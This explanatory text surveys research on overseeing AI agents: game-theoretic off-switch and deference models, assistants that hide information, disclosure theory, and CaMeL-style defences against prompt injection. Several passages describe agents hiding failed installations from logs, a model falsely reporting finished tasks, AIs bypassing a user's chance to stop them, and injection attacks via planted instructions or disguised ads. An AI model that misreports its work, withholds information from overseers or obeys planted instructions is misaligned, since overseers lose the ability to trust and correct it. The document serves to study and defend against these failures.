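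The AI should state its assumptions because the overseer may know something it doesn't. A parent who reads "I assumed that you live outside Washington State" can correct the aquarium calculation without seeing any of the pages the agent visited. Participants praised the lists of assumptions and used them to find errors. However, the researchers had written those lists by hand, and an agent may not notice that it has made an assumption. When a price depends on known facts, such as the visitor's age, home state and date of visit, the form can require the agent to state the value it used for each.

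For the pizza order, such a summary could fit on a few lines. Software would copy the items in the user's request and the items in the cart into two lists, side by side. The agent would add only the choices the user had left open, such as the size of the pizza. The user could then see the missing item by comparing the lists, and could approve the order without reading the log.

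## Agents that must report what only they can see

Someone who compares an order with a cart knows there is something to check, but in other jobs only the agent can notice a problem. A robot's sensors may detect a damaged shelf, or a coding agent may find a flaw in software that its user can't read. The overseer then depends on the agent to ask for a review.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) reduces this situation to two choices. The agent either goes ahead with a planned action or asks for review, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to defer to her. Tong's game, mentioned earlier, builds on this one with an agent and a human who share a goal but each know something the other doesn't.

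### The robot and the damaged shelf

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will shift the load. The floor operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a danger at 30%.

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is damaged | Chance if the shelf is sound |
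|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal retrieval | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |

A retrieval is worth −840 on average if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator therefore expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

which is better than the 0 she would get by stopping the robot. She would stop it only if she put the danger above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

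Asking for review costs 100. If the operator treats a request as routine, she will still put the danger at 30% and let the robot continue. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls, even though both of them wanted to prevent the accident and the robot knew enough to do so.

The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to 100%, and she stops the robot, for a loss of 100 instead of 840. She doesn't need to see the sensor readings or know what a bracket is, because she can now tell whether a retrieval is dangerous by whether the robot sends a request.

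The robot must also account for its uncertainty about what the operator values. It assigns a 50% probability to her wanting a dangerous retrieval stopped. If she would accept the retrieval anyway, the request wastes 100. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she would want it stopped is above 100/840, or about 12%. At 50%, the rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal, compared with never asking.

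For a single round with two possible shelf conditions and two kinds of operator, Tong proves that no joint rule does better than this one when the probability is above 12%. The operator's own estimate of the danger doesn't affect whether the robot should ask. If damaged shelves are rarer, the robot asks less often and the total benefit is smaller, but each request is worth just as much. But if the operator ignores what a request means, the robot has reason to ask only when she already puts the danger above 34%, so the avoidable accidents are the ones she considers unlikely.

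The rule works only if the robot doesn't also ask about safe retrievals. If it asked every time, the operator's estimate would still be 30% after a request. Claude Code's users had this problem when the agent asked before most steps, because they could infer little from a request about whether a particular command was dangerous.

### Learning from accidents or from requests

An operator who ignores requests can still learn from what happens if the same shelf stays damaged. In the warehouse, one retrieval gives her enough evidence to intervene. A toppled stack or dropped item proves that the shelf is damaged. Even a normal retrieval is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate of the chance of damage from 30% to 46%, above the 34% at which she would intervene. But the average loss from that one retrieval is 840.

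She learns more slowly when every outcome can happen in both conditions. For that case, Tong proves that the average number of rounds before she becomes willing to intervene lies between

L/η and (L + M)/η.

L is the gap between her estimate and her threshold, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). η is how far a round's outcome moves her towards the truth on average, and M is the most that one outcome can move her. Suppose she starts at 30% and needs to reach 34%, and a fault raises the chance of a dropped item from 10% to 20%. The formula then puts the average number of retrievals between 4 and 20.

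The robot can speed this up by asking whenever it detects danger, even if the operator ignores the first request. Tong models an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round. The first dangerous retrieval still goes ahead, and the request adds a penalty of 100, but the operator can stop all later dangerous retrievals. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, this policy beats never asking when there is more than about a 13% chance that she would want a dangerous retrieval stopped. The threshold is 12% for an operator who responds at once. Tong does not compare the policy with learning from accidents, and how best to combine the two is an open problem.

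### An off switch when each side sees only part

Disabling an off switch is another way to act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) showed that a robot has reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what she wants and she is reasonably rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is at least somewhat unsure what she wants. The 2016 game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows.

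*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI each observe part of the situation. The AI can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the AI off. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the situation and on whether the action goes through.

In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

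| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user knows her own version but not which code she is approving. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

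The user and the AI do better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits for her approval only when it has code for 2.0. She still blocks the code she is asked about if she has version 1.0 and allows it if she has version 2.0. Code for 1.0 now also runs on version 1.0, which adds 3 in one case out of four and raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best the pair can do. An AI with no goals of its own therefore takes away the user's chance to stop it in half the cases, because she would sometimes have stopped it by mistake.

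### More information can mean less deference

If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait for her at no loss. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues also show that better observations for either side never lower the best payoff the two can reach together. However, the AI does not always defer more as the human learns more.

In a second version of the example, the user's system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

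| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI does best to ask before running either type of code. She allows the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the AI does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is B, so she blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. This blocks only the combination worth −5 and raises the average payoff to 4/3. Always asking would average only 7/6, because she couldn't tell which type of code she was approving.

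Making the AI less informed can also make it defer less. Communication has similarly mixed effects. An AI that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer. In the first example, just telling her which code it has would raise the average payoff to 2. But if the AI can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring.

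These effects arise partly because waiting gives the user information, as the warehouse robot's request does. In the first example, a user whose AI waits can infer that the AI has code for 2.0. But the effects remain even if she ignores what waiting implies. If she does ignore it, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an AI that shares her goal may have a reason to prefer that she see less.

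Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model covers a single decision and assigns no penalty for using the human's attention. Its payoffs may also leave out things people care about. A company might reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep an AI that always waits, especially if it is unsure whether the AI shares its goals.

### Helpful assistants that hide things

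*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks when an assistant that shares the user's goal would deliberately show her less. It calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world but give her more information.

In the main example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, the toolkit from the earlier installation example. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but she doesn't. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one.

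Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for interfering disappears if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell the user what it knows. They still expect it to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. The filtered list can also be more informative than the full one, because a user who knows the assistant's rule can infer that every version still listed is compatible.

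An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees to find out what she wants. Suppose it will later choose between two kinds of computer for her, one built around graphics chips and one around ordinary processors. Today she is choosing between two machines with ordinary processors, so her choice won't reveal which kind she prefers. The assistant could make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

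A third reason is that the user makes mistakes. In Emmons and colleagues' model, people choose wrongly more often when two options are close in value. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A user who reads the full manual learns the exact values. In one version of the model, she picks the better option 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. A short summary tells her only which option is better. She then treats that option as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, picks it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. This reason depends heavily on the model of human error, because a real person who reads that one option is slightly better may have no trouble choosing it.

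Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The user sees one of them, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. The assistant can hide the user's number for any product, which makes her very unlikely to choose that product. When the assistant knew nothing that the user didn't, hiding numbers only reduced the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five numbers, which in effect made the choice for her. With a more careful user, hiding too many numbers removed information that she would have used well.

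Shared goals can also make an assistant reveal more. In the earlier example, training on people's judgments of logs taught an agent to hide failed installations. Emmons and colleagues describe a user deciding whether to run an experiment that needs CUDA. She gains 1 point if it works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the odds are even, so she does better not to run it. A log lets her run it only after a successful installation, which gains her half a point on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

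The filtered list is a problem for an overseer even when the assistant means well, because it would look the same if the assistant had removed compatible versions to steer her towards one it preferred. If the assistant can label the list, it could mark versions as incompatible instead of removing them, which would give her the same advice and let her check it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose any interference and let users override it.

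### When the agent wants something else

The warehouse robot's request is believable because the robot has no reason to mislead the operator. Suppose instead that it gets a private benefit from every completed retrieval, and knows she would stop a dangerous one if asked. If the benefit is 200, a dangerous retrieval is worth −640 to the robot and asking is worth −100, so it still asks. If the benefit is 800, the retrieval is worth −40, so it stays silent. An operator who still treated silence as a sign of safety would approve every dangerous retrieval.

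An agent can therefore give honest warnings despite some conflict of interest. Pay and liability can bring a human worker's interests closer to an employer's, but when they don't, the overseer needs another reason to believe the agent's reports. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication take one of two approaches. In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything without a direct penalty. In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

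In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk between a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the number. Suppose an agent knows how risky its work is on a scale from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to spend one minute on review for each point of risk, while the agent wants the review to be 10 minutes shorter. If the overseer believed exact scores, the agent would report 10 points too few.

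The agent can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 70. If it reports "low", the overseer expects an average risk of 35 and reviews for 35 minutes, and if it reports "high", the overseer reviews for 85 minutes. An agent whose work has a risk of exactly 70 wants 60 minutes, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Below 70 it prefers the shorter review and above 70 the longer one, so it has no reason to lie. Asking for a more precise score would not help, because the agent would understate the risk.

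How much the agent's reports can convey depends on how far its preferences are from the overseer's. If the agent wanted one minute less than the overseer, its reports could distinguish up to seven ranges, but if it wanted 25 minutes less, they would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under certain assumptions, communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Even then, informative communication isn't guaranteed. If the overseer ignores every message, the agent has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the overseer is right to ignore them.

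### When silence is bad news

An overseer can learn much more when the agent's statements are checkable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but any statement must be true. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers then pay for 100. If a seller says nothing, buyers can therefore rule out 100. A seller with 99 then gains by saying so, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number until only the empty box is left. Buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box, and that one who says "at least six apples" has exactly six.

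*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The argument could help the company whose agent deletes old files. Suppose the legal department's register issues a clearance for any file that is not on hold, and the agent can't forge one. If the agent is trying to get its requests approved, it will attach a clearance whenever it can. The overseer can then block every request without one. This works even if the agent would delete a file on hold when allowed to.

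But this depends on the overseer knowing that the agent could have obtained the evidence. If the register is unavailable for one harmless request in ten, out of 1,000 requests, 50 will lack a clearance because the file is on hold and 95 because the register is down. A missing clearance now means a 34% chance of a hold. Blocking all 145 requests still prevents every harmful deletion but also stops 95 harmless ones.

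Disclosure also has to be cheap. If labelling a box cost as much as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than about 20 would not bother. Buyers would then expect about 10 apples in an unlabelled box, but could no longer infer the exact number. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding senders or improving the receiver's outside information can leave the receiver worse off.

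The overseer must also draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman assumes rational buyers who expect the worst when a seller says nothing. If buyers instead assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples, sellers with few apples have a reason to stay silent. The warehouse operator made a similar mistake when she treated a request as routine.

Even a sceptical overseer has to know what the agent wants and which facts it could have disclosed. Buyers know that a seller wants a high price, so they know the seller would prefer to hide that there are few apples. An overseer who doesn't know an agent's aims may not know which facts the agent would prefer to hide. An operator who has never heard of shelf brackets won't notice that the robot's report doesn't mention them.

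## How the cases compare and how to redesign a task

The nine cases differ in what the overseer judges and in who controls the evidence.

| Case | What the verdict is about | What the overseer must know | Who produces the view | How judgment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One quantity, or whether an event may happen | How the system works | Instruments | Different states give the same readings |
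| Managers and clients | Effort, or whether a repair was right | What a good result is and what the worker gains | Results, inspectors and complaints | The worker neglects whatever nobody measures |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether a theorem is true | The statement, definitions, axioms and checker | The agent, with an independent checker | The theorem doesn't mean what the reader thinks |
| Checks chosen by the overseer | Whether a large piece of work is correct | How to check one item, and the complete list | The overseer picks, and the agent or outside records answer | Rare errors escape, or an item needs more context |
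| Debate | Which answer about a text is right | How to weigh the evidence | Two rival agents, with verified quotations | Both rivals miss or hide the same passage |
| Training from logs | Which of two runs is better | Which runs could have left each log | Software, but the agent's commands affect what it records | The agent learns to look good |
| Coding agents' commands | Whether the user permits an action | The request and what the action affects | The software that runs the agent | A deciding fact is missing, or consent is unclear |
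| AI-written summaries | Whether the work is right and complete | What the work should cover | The agent | Omissions leave no trace |
| Agents' own warnings | Whether to stop an action | When the agent would ask, and what it wants | The agent | The overseer takes silence for safety |

In all nine cases, the overseer does well when the verdict depends on a few facts that the agent can't fake. General knowledge can then make up for missing observations. For example, people who rely on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis need to know what the theorem states, but not how the proof works. Skill can't make up for a missing deciding fact, so even a very clever supervisor at the dairy can't tell a rinsed tank from a dirty one.

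The cases differ in how much the agent controls the view. It has no control over a thermometer. It can't rewrite an installation log, but it can choose commands that keep failures out of the log. It chooses every word of a summary. An agent can also write all 17 million lines of a proof, but a sound checker will still reject the proof if the theorem is false. Control over the view matters only if it lets a bad action produce the same view as a good one. A careless agent, for example, can easily write the same summary as a careful one.

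How hard an action is to judge also depends on whether the verdict is about permission, correctness or quality. As with coding agents, permission usually depends on a few facts, while correctness can depend on everything the work touches. A proof or a well-chosen check can make correctness much easier to judge. Quality is a matter of degree and often depends on the alternatives. For example, a reader can't tell whether a summary of a long inquiry is fair without knowing what else it could have included. Designers should therefore separate questions of permission from the rest of a job where they can. The file-deletion task is a good one to redesign because it is almost entirely about permission.

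### Redesigning the file-deletion task

The company's agent is allowed to delete files more than seven years old unless they are under legal hold. Suppose it proposes to delete 10,000 old files, of which 500 are on hold. An overseer who sees only the files' ages and approves every request would let the agent delete all 500 files on hold.

The most useful change is to add a hold flag from a separate records system, which the legal department maintains and the agent can't edit. If the system misses 1% of holds, the overseer blocks the deletion of 495 of the 500 held files and the company loses five. Someone has to enter each hold and lift it when the lawsuit ends. If outdated flags cover 2% of the other 9,500 files, the company keeps 190 files it doesn't need. If a hold takes a day to reach the system, the files it covers are unprotected for that day.

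The company could instead make deletion reversible. Each file goes into a holding area for 30 days, and its owner gets a notice. If owners catch 90% of the mistakes, the company loses 50 held files without the flag. With both protections, the expected loss is

500 × P(flag misses the hold) × P(owner misses it, given that the flag did).

If the two fail independently, this is 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5, or one file in every two batches of this size.

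| Design | Held files lost |
|---|---|
| Approve every deletion | 500 |
| Recovery period alone | 50 |
| Hold flag alone | 5 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 0.5 |
| Both, if owners catch only a fifth of what the flag misses | 4 |
| Both, if owners catch none of what the flag misses | 5 |

The flags and the file owners may well fail on the same files. The legal department might overlook a file because the employee who owned it has left, and then nobody reads the notice either. To detect this, the company would have to study holds that its records system really did miss. The owners' overall record wouldn't be enough, because they could miss all five unflagged files and 45 of the other 495 and still catch 90% of the 500. Removing some flags at random to test the owners wouldn't work either, because most of those files would have attentive owners.

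The flag can also make the owners less careful, because it reduces the share of notices that concern held files from one in 20 to five in 9,315. Owners may stop reading the notices, much as Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. At ten seconds each, the notices take about 26 hours of staff time. Reading them rescues 4.5 files if the failures are independent, but only one if owners catch a fifth of what the flag misses.

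Software could also check the records system again just before it erases a file. If three of the five missing holds were merely late, this would save three files without taking up anyone's attention. No recovery period suits a file that the company must erase by a fixed date, for example under a privacy law.

The recovery period also protects nothing if the agent can empty the holding area. The company should therefore narrow the agent's set of actions by replacing its general delete command with a tool that moves one named file into the holding area. A separate program does the erasing. The agent then can't free up a full disk in an emergency or merge duplicate files, so a person has to do those jobs.

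Narrowing also helps against attackers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a defence in which a model, before work begins, discards every tool the task doesn't need. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks can use the permitted tools. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent that may send email can still send private data to the wrong person. If the company's agent emails the owners itself, someone could trick it into sending a confidential contract to a competitor.

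### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

One defence against prompt injections is to fix the agent's plan before it reads anything that an outsider could have written. The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it has three parts:

1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
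2. A reader, also a language model, extracts values such as names and dates from untrusted material. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results, which the planner never sees.

For the file-deletion task, the planner might write:

```
for f in find_files(min_age_years=7):
    if not on_hold(f):
        move_to_holding_area(f)
        owner = ask_reader("Find the owner's email address", f)
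        send_email(owner, "We will erase this in 30 days", attach=f)
```

An instruction in a document, such as "erase the audit folder too", can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the document. But whoever wrote the document could put a false address in it, and the program would email the file to an outsider. CaMeL labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies. A policy requiring addresses to come from a trusted source would block the email. A better plan would be to look up the owner in the staff directory.

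An overseer can approve such a plan without seeing the files, but needs the request, the plan, the policies and a correct list of trusted sources. Whatever the files contain, the agent can take only the steps in the plan, a property called *control-flow integrity*.

Software can also check the plan in advance. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, maps every order in which a plan's steps could run, then checks the map against rules such as "never move a file before checking for a hold". In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for handling security alerts, it caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test doesn't show how often CaMeL fails in ordinary use.

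### Benchmark results and the tasks it rules out

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it. In the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, whose planner then treated the text as the user's own words. Passing such text through a separate channel that the second planner couldn't see stopped every attack. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, already resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL. Attackers who adapt to a particular model might do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

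CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. For example, when a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, the program sometimes continued anyway.

These tests used no policies on data, which can reduce task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a set of banking tasks. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as without them.

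To describe which tasks suit a planner that can't see the data, let T(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the data are d. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

A task is data-independent if one plan is right for every situation the planner can't tell apart. This resembles the condition for a sufficient view, with the planner in the overseer's place. Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent because the program can pass them on unread, but creating a calendar event only if one of them contains a meeting request depends on what the emails say. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, as data-dependent. The share is 5% for office tasks but over 40% for banking and for the messaging service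 Slack.

A planner can handle some of these tasks by writing a branch for each possibility. Untrusted data can then affect which branch the agent follows but can't add one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an ad as a cookie notice, so that the agent followed its branch for cookie notices and clicked the ad.

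Branches don't help when the steps come from the data, as in "read this file and follow its instructions". In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, CaMeL's planner got around this by writing a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so the attacker's instructions worked too. Garby and colleagues' own agent can declare an untrusted value trusted, which makes some of these tasks possible. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

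*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a stricter way to accept untrusted values. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that hasn't seen the post works out which answers to expect, and ordinary software then accepts the name only if it matches one of them. An attacker can make the check fail but can't choose what passes. On one benchmark, an agent using this check completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design, and no attacks succeeded. The check can't help with a value that can't be predicted from trusted sources, such as the account number on a new supplier's first invoice.

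### Work that resists redesign

Suppose the company now tells its agent to delete the files that nobody will need. No records system lists them. One file's value may depend on the others, for instance if it is the only surviving explanation of why the company chose a supplier. A 30-day recovery period is little help if someone needs a file five years later. A fixed plan would limit what the agent could do, but a model would still have to read each file and decide whether to delete it. As *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes, text can sway a model's judgment even if the model doesn't mistake it for a command. An overseer could read a sample of the files, but would judge each one without knowing what the agent had learned from the rest.

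Research often requires this kind of judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a proposal to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

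The argument rests on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

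Sound studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw when the assumption is false, the chance is at least 5%. The hold flag and the file owners also shared a weakness, but in that case the company could find out later which holds both had missed. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of a model share their training and parameters.

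One reply is that human research is also full of errors, and science corrects them over time. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but answer that people can correct only the failures they survive, and that they might not survive the release of a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment.

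Another reply is that much research is hard to check only because checking is expensive. A laboratory with enough money can repeat a month-long experiment. This makes the problem considerably smaller, but repeating an experiment doesn't show whether it measured the right thing.

The evidence for undetected errors is also indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The test shows that models can misreport their work, but the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss when they lack such knowledge.

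Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for such work. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need some way to tell whether it had. Or they could use methods such as debate to break a hard judgment into easier ones, though existing methods don't combine answers well when their errors are correlated. Researchers could try both approaches on finished projects whose outcomes the agents haven't seen. Good results would be encouraging, but they would cover only questions that people eventually managed to answer.
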